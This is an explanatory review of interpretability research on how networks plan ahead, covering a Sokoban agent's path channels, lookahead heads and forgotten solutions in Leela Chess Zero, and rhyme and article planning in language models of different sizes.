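In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how this finished agent builds its plan. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every square. In 59 of the 96 channels, which the researchers call path channels, the activations represent future movements. For example, a high activation for a square in a box-right channel means that a box on that square will move right. Some path channels hold moves that the agent will make soon, and others hold later moves, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

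Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the agent's success rate by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41 per cent. Direct edits to the path channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, direct edits worked 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for probe-based edits. The probes had apparently mixed the path channels with channels that only correlated with them, so the earlier figures understated how strongly the plan controls behaviour.

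The plan grows through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how activations on one square affect nearby squares at the next tick. The network first activates a few squares around the boxes and targets. Some kernels then extend each route forwards from a box, while others extend it backwards from a target. Suppose that a box has to travel six squares to the right, and that each end of the route grows by one square per tick:

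```
tick 1:   >  .  .  .  .  >  T
tick 2:   >  >  .  .  >  >  T
tick 3:   >  >  >  >  >  >  T
```

The box starts on the leftmost square, and each arrow is an activation in the box-right channel. The real kernels can cover more than one square per tick, and the kernels for turning corners are weaker, so the network tends to continue in a straight line. In this simplified example, a route of six squares takes three ticks, or one ordinary move, and a route of twelve takes six ticks. This fits the corridor test, in which longer corridors required more thinking steps.

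Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry the negative values back along the route, which erases it and lets other routes develop. In one test level, the route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall, and the erasure spread back to a junction where a different branch took over. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the erasure stopped and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

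When two routes require different pushes from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with a box that could reach its target by going right then down, or down then right. Both routes were present at the first tick, and one disappeared within two moves. After the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

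Four other networks trained from different random seeds had similar path channels, extension kernels and competition, so the mechanism is probably not peculiar to one run. But these results come only from finished networks, so they don't show whether the parts of the mechanism formed together or one at a time.

The mechanism also helps explain a sharp limit on how far the agent can plan. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced the agent's output layers with simple probes so that it could play on boards larger than the 10 by 10 ones used in training. On levels where it had to push boxes along a long zigzag, it solved every board up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, no matter how many thinking steps it received. All these sizes include the outer walls.

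Taufeeque and colleagues later multiplied the relevant connection weights by 1.2, and the same network solved zigzags on boards of up to 25 by 25. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. The original network evidently had the method for longer routes, but its connections were too weak to keep those routes active. If these connections strengthen gradually during training, the network could therefore suddenly begin to solve boards of a particular size.

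### The dispute over search

Researchers disagree about whether building a plan in this way amounts to search. Bush and colleagues think it does, and describe the agent's method as a bidirectional search that evaluates its plans. They give examples in which the agent first plans to push a box through a corridor where it could not get behind the box, then switches to a longer route. In other examples, it plans to push two boxes to the same target, then assigns one elsewhere. The agent also usually found a new route when the researchers added a wall across the old one.

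These examples come from handcrafted levels that the researchers chose to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often such corrections occur. A network could also correct a plan without comparing it with another, by deleting a blocked route and extending whatever remains. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the longer one. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for alternatives.

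The 2024 study by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had tentatively reached the opposite conclusion. The agent does estimate how much reward it will get from the current position, and a probe given a whole layer could predict this estimate almost perfectly. The researchers looked for separate estimates for different plans and found none. They suspected that the overall estimate mainly reflects how many squares the agent expects to walk across. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also describe a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on one target, a conflict the agent resolved in the examples from Bush and colleagues.

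The 2025 follow-up, by some of the same researchers, is much closer to Bush and colleagues' view. It confirms that the plan grows from both ends, and argues that the activations in the path channels resemble values, since targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it and the network selects the strongest route. It calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, as did an earlier forum post about the work, *Pacing outside the box*. That label depends partly on how one defines an optimizer, but the mechanism also matters for the narrower question of whether the agent searches.

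The disagreement is now about what counts as evaluating a plan. The network can represent two routes for a box at once and suppress one of them, which the dead-end filler in the fork example never does. But although every step reduces the agent's reward, the activations for a route don't become weaker as it gets longer. The network usually chooses the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. When two routes are equally good, a bias in the weights determines which one the network chooses.

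This is reasonable evidence for a rudimentary search among routes for individual boxes. It is much weaker evidence that the agent compares complete plans for all four boxes by their consequences, which is what people usually mean when they compare a network to a chess engine. We cannot tell from the training studies when even the rudimentary search began. Probe scores could rise because the network had learned to extend routes, before it had learned to erase bad routes or choose between competing ones. To separate these steps, researchers would have to look for the kernels and the competition between channels at the early checkpoints, and test each with interventions.

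## Lookahead inside a finished chess network

The Sokoban agents were small networks trained for research, while Leela Chess Zero is one of the world's strongest chess engines and was built to win games. Chess also makes lookahead harder, because an opponent makes half of the future moves. Nearly all of the evidence comes from networks that had finished training. This evidence can show how lookahead varies with the position, the distance and the layer, but not when lookahead began or how quickly it developed.

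### A network that learns from search

When Leela plays as an engine, a Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations with the network's help. Besides its move probabilities, the network provides an estimate of who will win. The search starts from the current position again and again, each time following the moves with the highest value of

Q + cP√M / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, M is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c sets the weight of the second term. At first, the search mostly tries moves the network favours. As the counts grow, Q matters more. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

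These counts also serve as the network's training target. If the search uses 800 of its 1,000 tries on a sacrifice, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards 80 per cent. The network therefore learns to predict in one pass what a search through many positions would find. Lookahead would help with this, but so would a large stock of good rules of thumb.

Jenner and colleagues removed the search because otherwise they could not have separated the network's own lookahead from the hand-written program's. Even without search, the network was rated over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. According to *Chessformer* (2026), this type of design made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger. Each square has its own activations, and attention can carry information between any two squares. The output stage scores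 a move using only the activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers would likewise store future moves on the squares involved.

### How a future move affects the present one

In the knight sacrifice described at the beginning, the knight moves to g6, a pawn captures it, and the rook gives checkmate on h4. Chess researchers often count each side's turn as a separate move, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, changing the activations on h4 should affect the probability of the knight move.

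To test this, the researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered position, for example one with a piece added or removed. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker version of the network. This focused the test on whatever Leela computes that the weaker network does not. They measured each effect in log odds,

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from that square, the altered square and the landing square of the first move, even the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

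The most important square was the altered square in early layers, the landing square of the third move around layers 10 and 11, and the landing square of the first move after layer 12. Information about a future move was apparently travelling to where the output stage could use it.

One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, carries some of this information. Like every head in the network, it has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares, which determine how much information passes between them. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, its largest entry connected the landing squares of the third and first moves. When the researchers set the entry for those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing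 the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

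The probe with 92 per cent accuracy has the same structure as L12H12. It receives the landing square x of the first move, and gives every square y a score as a possible landing square for the third:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_x)

where h_x and h_y are the activations on the two squares and U and V are learned matrices. The probe therefore has some help, because it already knows the first move. But the interventions show that the network uses the information on these squares.

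The evidence that the network stores the complete line of moves is weaker. Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when that square differed from the landing squares of the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest this is because the reply was usually obvious, or because suppressing the opponent's best defence does not make the first move look worse.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

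The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved because they would not have known which line to look for in the others. The 92 per cent is therefore the probe's accuracy on solved puzzles only.

The selection also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These made up 47 per cent of the original collection and 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so the averages mainly describe sacrifices.

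We also can't infer from the puzzle selection whether lookahead depends on network size. The weaker version of Leela failed all of these puzzles, but it might still look ahead less accurately, or look ahead and then choose a different move. Jenner and colleagues used it to find difficult positions and did not test it for lookahead.

### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. For example, in a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

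The network handled these types differently. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles but mattered less elsewhere. Puzzles in which all three moves land on the same square depended more on two heads in layer 11. In 123 puzzles, patching any single head had little effect. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in longer lines without checkmate.

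Cruz then looked for the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but still better than on a network with random weights. Patching also showed that these later moves could influence the first. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but the count includes the move the network is about to make, so the seventh move is the player's third after the current one.

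The effect of a later move depended on the two moves before it. It was strongest when the opponent replied on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It was weakest when the player moved to the square where the opponent had just landed. The same pattern held for moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, which suggests that the network reuses some of the same mechanisms at different distances. If so, it could learn to look further ahead during training without a new mechanism for every extra move.

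The decline with distance also appears in how well networks play. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested a newer and wider Leela network called BT4, without search, on puzzles that end in checkmate:

| Player's moves to checkmate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

Unlike the fine-tuned language models on star graphs, BT4 does not fail abruptly at a particular distance. However, longer mates also tend to be harder in other ways, and a network can often pick a strong first move without computing the final one.

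*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates this problem. It groups puzzles by how deeply Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, must search before it selects the right move. On 462 puzzles requiring a depth of at least six, a video-generating model with no search chose the correct first move 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for a rule that looks one move ahead. The model was less accurate on deep puzzles than on the easiest ones, but its accuracy did not keep falling as the required depth rose from 2 to 30. The model was probably not looking 30 moves ahead. A conventional engine may need a deep search to confirm a move that a network can recognize from patterns.

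Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line, using 609 positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This is evidence that later moves in both lines affect the choice. It does not show that the network compares the lines before its output stage, because lowering the score of one move automatically raises the probability of the other.

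Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only 30 of which are active on any square, and traced which features affected each candidate move. The important features for the two most likely moves overlapped by only 7 per cent on average. When one move was much more likely than the other, the overlap was 1.6 per cent, and removing a feature affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook checkmate on h4, features for the rook's attack on h4 fed into the representation of the knight move.

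The approximation misses some of what BT4 computes, and the knight sacrifice is a single case. But together with Cruz's results, this evidence makes a simple form of search more plausible than the original study did. The network appears to assess several moves in parallel and select among them in its output. In at least some positions, it appears to take the moves' later consequences into account. Neither study shows that it routinely compares complete lines of play. Cruz leaves open whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

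### Playing strength from layer to layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured how the network's choices develop within a single pass. They used a version of the logit lens, which removes the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and sends the activations at that point to the output stage. This gives a preferred move for each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. They then had these partial networks play each other and calculated their Elo ratings. A player with a 400-point Elo lead should score about 91 per cent of the points.

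| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 2 | 730 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 8 | 1030 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises by 642 points up to layer 5, by only 124 over the next six layers, and by 1,151 over the last three. The last rise is sharp across layers, though it passes through intermediate values.

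Patching shows that the third move is influential by layer 10, so lookahead does not start at layer 12. At layer 10, the information is mainly on the third move's landing square, where it has little effect on the first move's score. The logit lens only registers information that the output stage can already use. Strength begins to climb steeply at layer 12, where L12H12 moves such information to the first move's square. Part of the jump may therefore come from moving results that the network had already computed.

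Individual decisions can also change direction several times. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3. These are the probabilities of that move and two losing alternatives:

| Last layer used | Knight to g3 | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
| 11 | 39.1% | 22.4% | 28.3% |
| 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% |
| 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
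| 14 | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The network ranks the correct move first at layer 6, then puts a queen check first and later a rook move, before finally ranking the correct move first by a wide margin. Sandmann and colleagues found that the ranking of moves generally bore little relation to the final ranking until the last few layers. The network was reordering the moves, not just becoming more confident in an early choice.

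A change of layer is also different from a change of horizon. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players. It receives an Elo rating as an input, so a researcher can change the level of play without changing any weights. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured the effect m on the score of a move. The average depth of the computation was then

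Σ(layer × m) / Σm

with the sums taken over all the heads.

Litman first tested forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps, with the largest changes at the lowest ratings. For knight forks, two heads in later layers became much more influential, while the effect of an early head stayed roughly constant.

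This gradual shift does not show that Maia-3 looks further ahead at higher ratings, since a higher rating setting can involve later layers without extending the lookahead. The average also moved to later layers for quiet moves and blunders. Litman compared the shift for winning moves with the shift for the best alternative in the same position and found no clear difference between checkmates in one, two and three moves.

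### Solutions that the network finds but does not play

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer prefers the correct move but the full network chooses another. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using selection criteria similar to those of the original study, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent in its position, so the network could finish the winning line if someone else played the first move.

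An intermediate layer might still find the right move by luck, because simple rules of thumb often favour checks and captures. More than three quarters of the correct moves were checks, and a similar share were captures. The researchers therefore repeated the earlier lookahead tests. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Removing the single link in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases.

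The most direct evidence comes from forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the link in L12H12 knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, so lookahead evidently helped produce a solution there that the last layer then overrode. In the rest, the network may have used other paths, or a rule of thumb may have been enough.

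The network usually replaces the solution with a safer move. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. Yet its separate output for estimating the winner rated the position after the correct move more highly in 97 per cent.

To see where this preference arises, the researchers calculated how much the moves favoured at each layer would improve features such as king safety. Later layers put more weight on safety and less on attack. The researchers then added a direction to the activations at layer 13, which reduced the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

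Steering did more than restore discarded solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed without steering and failed 129 that it had solved. The gains included 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the improvement may come from more aggressive play, which chess puzzles reward. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the preference for safety is probably a cause of the failures, but the 71.7 per cent does not measure how many solutions lookahead had found.

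The same preference may well help in ordinary games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), training a chess network on puzzles raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.85 to 96.80 per cent but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training target favours the safer moves. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that produces this target gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its tries, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The network seems to have learned a preference for safer moves that works in most games, and applied it to these puzzles even though it doesn't work there.

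BT4 can make a similar mistake. In one position Lin and colleagues analysed, the queen could give immediate checkmate, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture a higher one. When they suppressed the feature that detects one of the player's own pawns, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 per cent. They attribute the error to the network overvaluing defence.

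These cases make it harder to tell from behaviour when lookahead developed during training. A network could start to solve a puzzle because it has learned to look ahead or because a competing preference has weakened, and its accuracy would jump either way.

### What chess networks learn during training

The best-known study of a chess network during training, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), examines knowledge of the game rather than planning. It follows DeepMind's AlphaZero network through a million training steps. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and Leela uses a similar method. The researchers trained linear probes at every layer of successive checkpoints for concepts such as material advantage, king safety and whether a piece is pinned.

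Many concepts were hard to read from any layer until about 32,000 steps. After that, probe accuracy rose steeply through the earlier layers and usually levelled off by the tenth of 20 layers. The change happened about 3 per cent of the way through training, when AlphaZero was also improving in many other ways. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), describes the development of concepts as remarkably consistent across training runs.

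One of the concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. This comes close to lookahead, but McGrath and colleagues note that their method finds correlations, not causes. Stockfish's measure of threats also became harder to read from the network as its play improved, so a falling probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost an ability.

The errors of one probe give a further hint of lookahead in the fully trained network. The probe predicted Stockfish's evaluation of a position, and some of its predictions were far off. In all 12 extreme cases where its prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The network's activations may already have reflected the coming capture, while Stockfish's score counted the pieces still on the board. But these are a few outliers from the end of training, and capturing a queen requires very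 little foresight.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero network that plays the board game Hex. They found that the tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them, as one would expect if the network gradually learns the results of search. Concepts related to long-term planning were clearest in the network's middle layers, and those related to short-term planning at the end of the game were clearest in its final layers. However, these concepts describe positions rather than particular future moves.

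Evidence on network size is mostly about behaviour too. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), chess transformers without search generally solved more puzzles as they grew, provided they had enough training data. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compares an ordinary transformer with one trained to predict future moves and positions as well. After training on 10,000 games, they chose the best move in the following shares of positions:

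| Layers | Ordinary transformer | Trained to predict the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 26.6% |
| 4 | 23.1% | 36.5% |
| 8 | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| 16 | 21.6% | 42.9% |

The second network improves quickly at first and then more slowly as it gets deeper, with no sign of a late jump. But it was explicitly trained to predict the future, so this does not show how lookahead would arise without such training.

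Nobody appears to have repeated the patching tests for future moves across Leela's checkpoints or on a range of network sizes. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks from a public archive, with different widths, depths and training histories, but they tested the causes in only one. The same archive could supply networks for a study of lookahead, which would need to test every network on the same puzzles, including those the weaker networks fail. If researchers used only the puzzles each network solved, they would exclude the cases in which lookahead is absent, incomplete or overridden.

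## Planning ahead for a word in language models of different sizes

Developers usually release language models in families of several sizes, so researchers can compare planning across network sizes, a comparison that is missing for Leela. The planning is much simpler than a chess combination, since in most of these experiments the model only has to prepare for one later word.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model's computation with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognizable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had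 written any of the second line. This suggests that the model, although it writes one token at a time, considered possible rhymes in advance instead of improvising most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model dropped the comparison with "like" and wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line about grey clouds and raindrops, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green". In the carrot poem, steering from "rabbit" and "habit" to "green" had an effect only at the line break.

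Claude's couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, requires that the model's representation of a later word, or of a property such as its rhyme, leads the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, requires that the representation also shapes the words before that later word. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may later lead it to produce the word. But the model would write "is" in any case, so this is only forward planning.

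The model also had two candidate words for the couplet, and when the researchers removed one, it used the other. That resembles part of a search, but nobody has shown how the model compared the candidates. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their approximation missed some or because the model does not always plan. They studied only one model, whose size Anthropic has not published, so their results cannot show how the ability to plan depends on size.

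### Whether next-word training rewards preparation

Training scores each prediction separately, which might seem to give a model no reason to prepare for later words. But later predictions draw on activations from earlier positions, so training also adjusts the computation at each position to help with what follows. If θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, the training signal is the sum of

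∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i  for all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. Those with j > i reward preparation for later ones.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained "myopic" models without the gradient terms that reward preparing for later tokens. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, the information that later positions use must be a by-product of predicting the next token. They call such by-products breadcrumbs. If it does worse, the ordinary model must have been computing something specifically for later use, which they call pre-caching.

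They first built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and usually has to return it. With probability p, it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine. When p is 0.01, over 90 per cent of these sines are never needed. The ordinary model still computed them in advance and had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

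On ordinary text, by contrast, a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the reduction in loss that came from seeing earlier text. It did better than the ordinary model near the beginning of a text, where there is little earlier computation to draw on.

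In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew. Wu and colleagues started these runs from models already trained in the ordinary way, so part of the difference might reflect how much the larger ones had to relearn. Pre-caching is also broader than planning. For example, a stored sine is useful later, but it does not represent a future output or influence what the model writes in the meantime.

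### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

English articles provide a simple test of backward planning, as in the earlier example of "an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to five Qwen-3 models and looked for features that represented the coming noun:

| Model size | Chooses "an" where it is needed | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
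| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often at 8 billion | Far fewer active when the model is wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of cases | Many active, whether it is right or wrong |

The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out what was coming. In a similar task, models had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out that one dog remained, but they produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

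Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun features influence the article. When a model had correctly chosen "an", they set the features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so these models had a partial mechanism that was often too weak to determine the output. Boosting random features did not help. The edits had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is far more common and the models choose it by default.

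The noun features evidently work partly through later features that promote a particular article, since the edits had much less effect when the researchers blocked all paths through other features. This counts against the objection that a feature for "accountant" might directly raise the probability of "an" simply because the two often occur together. Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they found a similar mechanism. They had less success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

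In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found that steering much smaller models towards a different noun can change how often they use "a" and "an". They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights on questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart". At the end of a question about an eye, they steered the model towards "heart" by adding a vector to its activations. The vector represents the difference between "eye" questions and "heart" questions. All 23 models then used "a" more often and "an" less often.

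Hanna and Ameisen required a model to choose "an" despite a strong preference for "a", while Maar and colleagues looked for a shift in how often each article appeared. Maar and colleagues also began their prompts with two solved examples, one with each article, and kept only nouns for which small models could answer most of the questions. A model in which the noun only weakly influenced the article could pass their test and still write "a accountant" most of the time.

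Steering might also change the article without changing a plan, if the vector carries information about the article itself. Maar and colleagues checked for this in Gemma3 27B with a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. After steering, 93 per cent of the model's answers used "is" instead of "are", and 58 per cent gave the number as 1. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered 1, so steering had changed the planned number as well as the verb. But this was one of their best cases. Across the test questions, steering changed the number at most 9 per cent of the time.

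### Redirecting a rhyme

Maar and colleagues used the same method on couplets, with ten groups of rhyming words. To steer from the "sick" group to the "pain" group, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines from each group and added

1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

at a single position in a new couplet. For instance, one first line ended in "reddish brick", and Gemma2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it preferred to end the line with "sun and rain".

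When Maar and colleagues steered at the last word of the first line, the rhyme changed in all 23 models, usually about as reliably as the models rhymed without steering. They concluded that planning is present in models with 1 billion weights or more.

However, this intervention cannot separate planning from improvisation. A model that improvises could write most of the second line and only then use the activations at "brick" to choose a rhyme. If a researcher has changed those activations to resemble the ones at "pain", this model will also end the line with a rhyme for "pain", because the intervention has in effect replaced the word to be rhymed with. Such a replacement is especially likely in the early layers, where the activations at a word contain little besides the word itself, which is where last-word steering typically worked.

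The line break is a better place to intervene, because the rhyming word is not there. If changing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position and used it later. Ma and Rui patched both positions in 14 models, using activations from a first line with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer:

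| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

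Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Patching the single best layer at that position redirected 63 per cent of its rhymes (95 per cent interval 48 to 78 per cent).

The two studies have consistent results where they used the same test. Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break and found a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. When Ma and Rui repeated their comparison with steering instead of patching, they again found an effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues base their claim that planning starts at 1 billion weights on results from the other position.

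Probes would have suggested yet another threshold. Ma and Rui measured how much better a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break than from the first word after it. In Gemma-3, this advantage was clearly above zero at every size and grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion weights but clear in the largest models. However, the advantage was also present in Gemma-3-12B, where patching the line break never changed the rhyme.

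In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the line-break effect in smaller models and did not find it. One test on Gemma 2 2B used pairs of poems that were identical except for the word at the end of the third line. Patching every layer at the line break moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 completions, compared with 4 without patching, a difference within the range of chance. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so the model had stored information there about the previous rhyme but did not use it to choose the next one.

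Jacopin also injected features for particular words at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 completions, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. One line began with the injected word "around" and still ended in "out", which fit the original rhyme. The intervention was evidently strong enough to change the text, but its effect did not last to the end of the line. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the result for Claude generalizes, not as a refutation of it.

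### Preparing the words before the rhyme

Even a causal effect at the line break is not enough to show that the model planned the whole second line. Gemma-3-27B might copy the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line to the line break, then retrieve it at the end of the second line. That would be forward planning, but the model need not choose the words in between to lead up to the rhyme. Ma and Rui counted only which rhyme the model produced, so their results do not settle whether it chose those words that way.

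Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words of a line suggest its rhyme by removing the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second. The model then had to supply the word missing from, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, it had no rhyme to follow, so it would often produce "trick" or a similar-sounding word only if the rest of the line suggested one. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

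This is evidence of backward planning, but a model could pass the test without it. A model might favour rhyming words throughout the second line and stop as soon as one fits. The words just before the end would then suit the rhyme because the line ended only where a rhyming word fit. The first line can also set a theme that makes certain endings more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with a stricter comparison. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. This steering switched about 40 per cent of the completed couplets to the new rhyme in the 8- and 14-billion-weight models. They then took a second line written with steering and another written without it, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model finish both. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either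 line, though it should have done so more often after the steered line if that line had been written to lead up to it.

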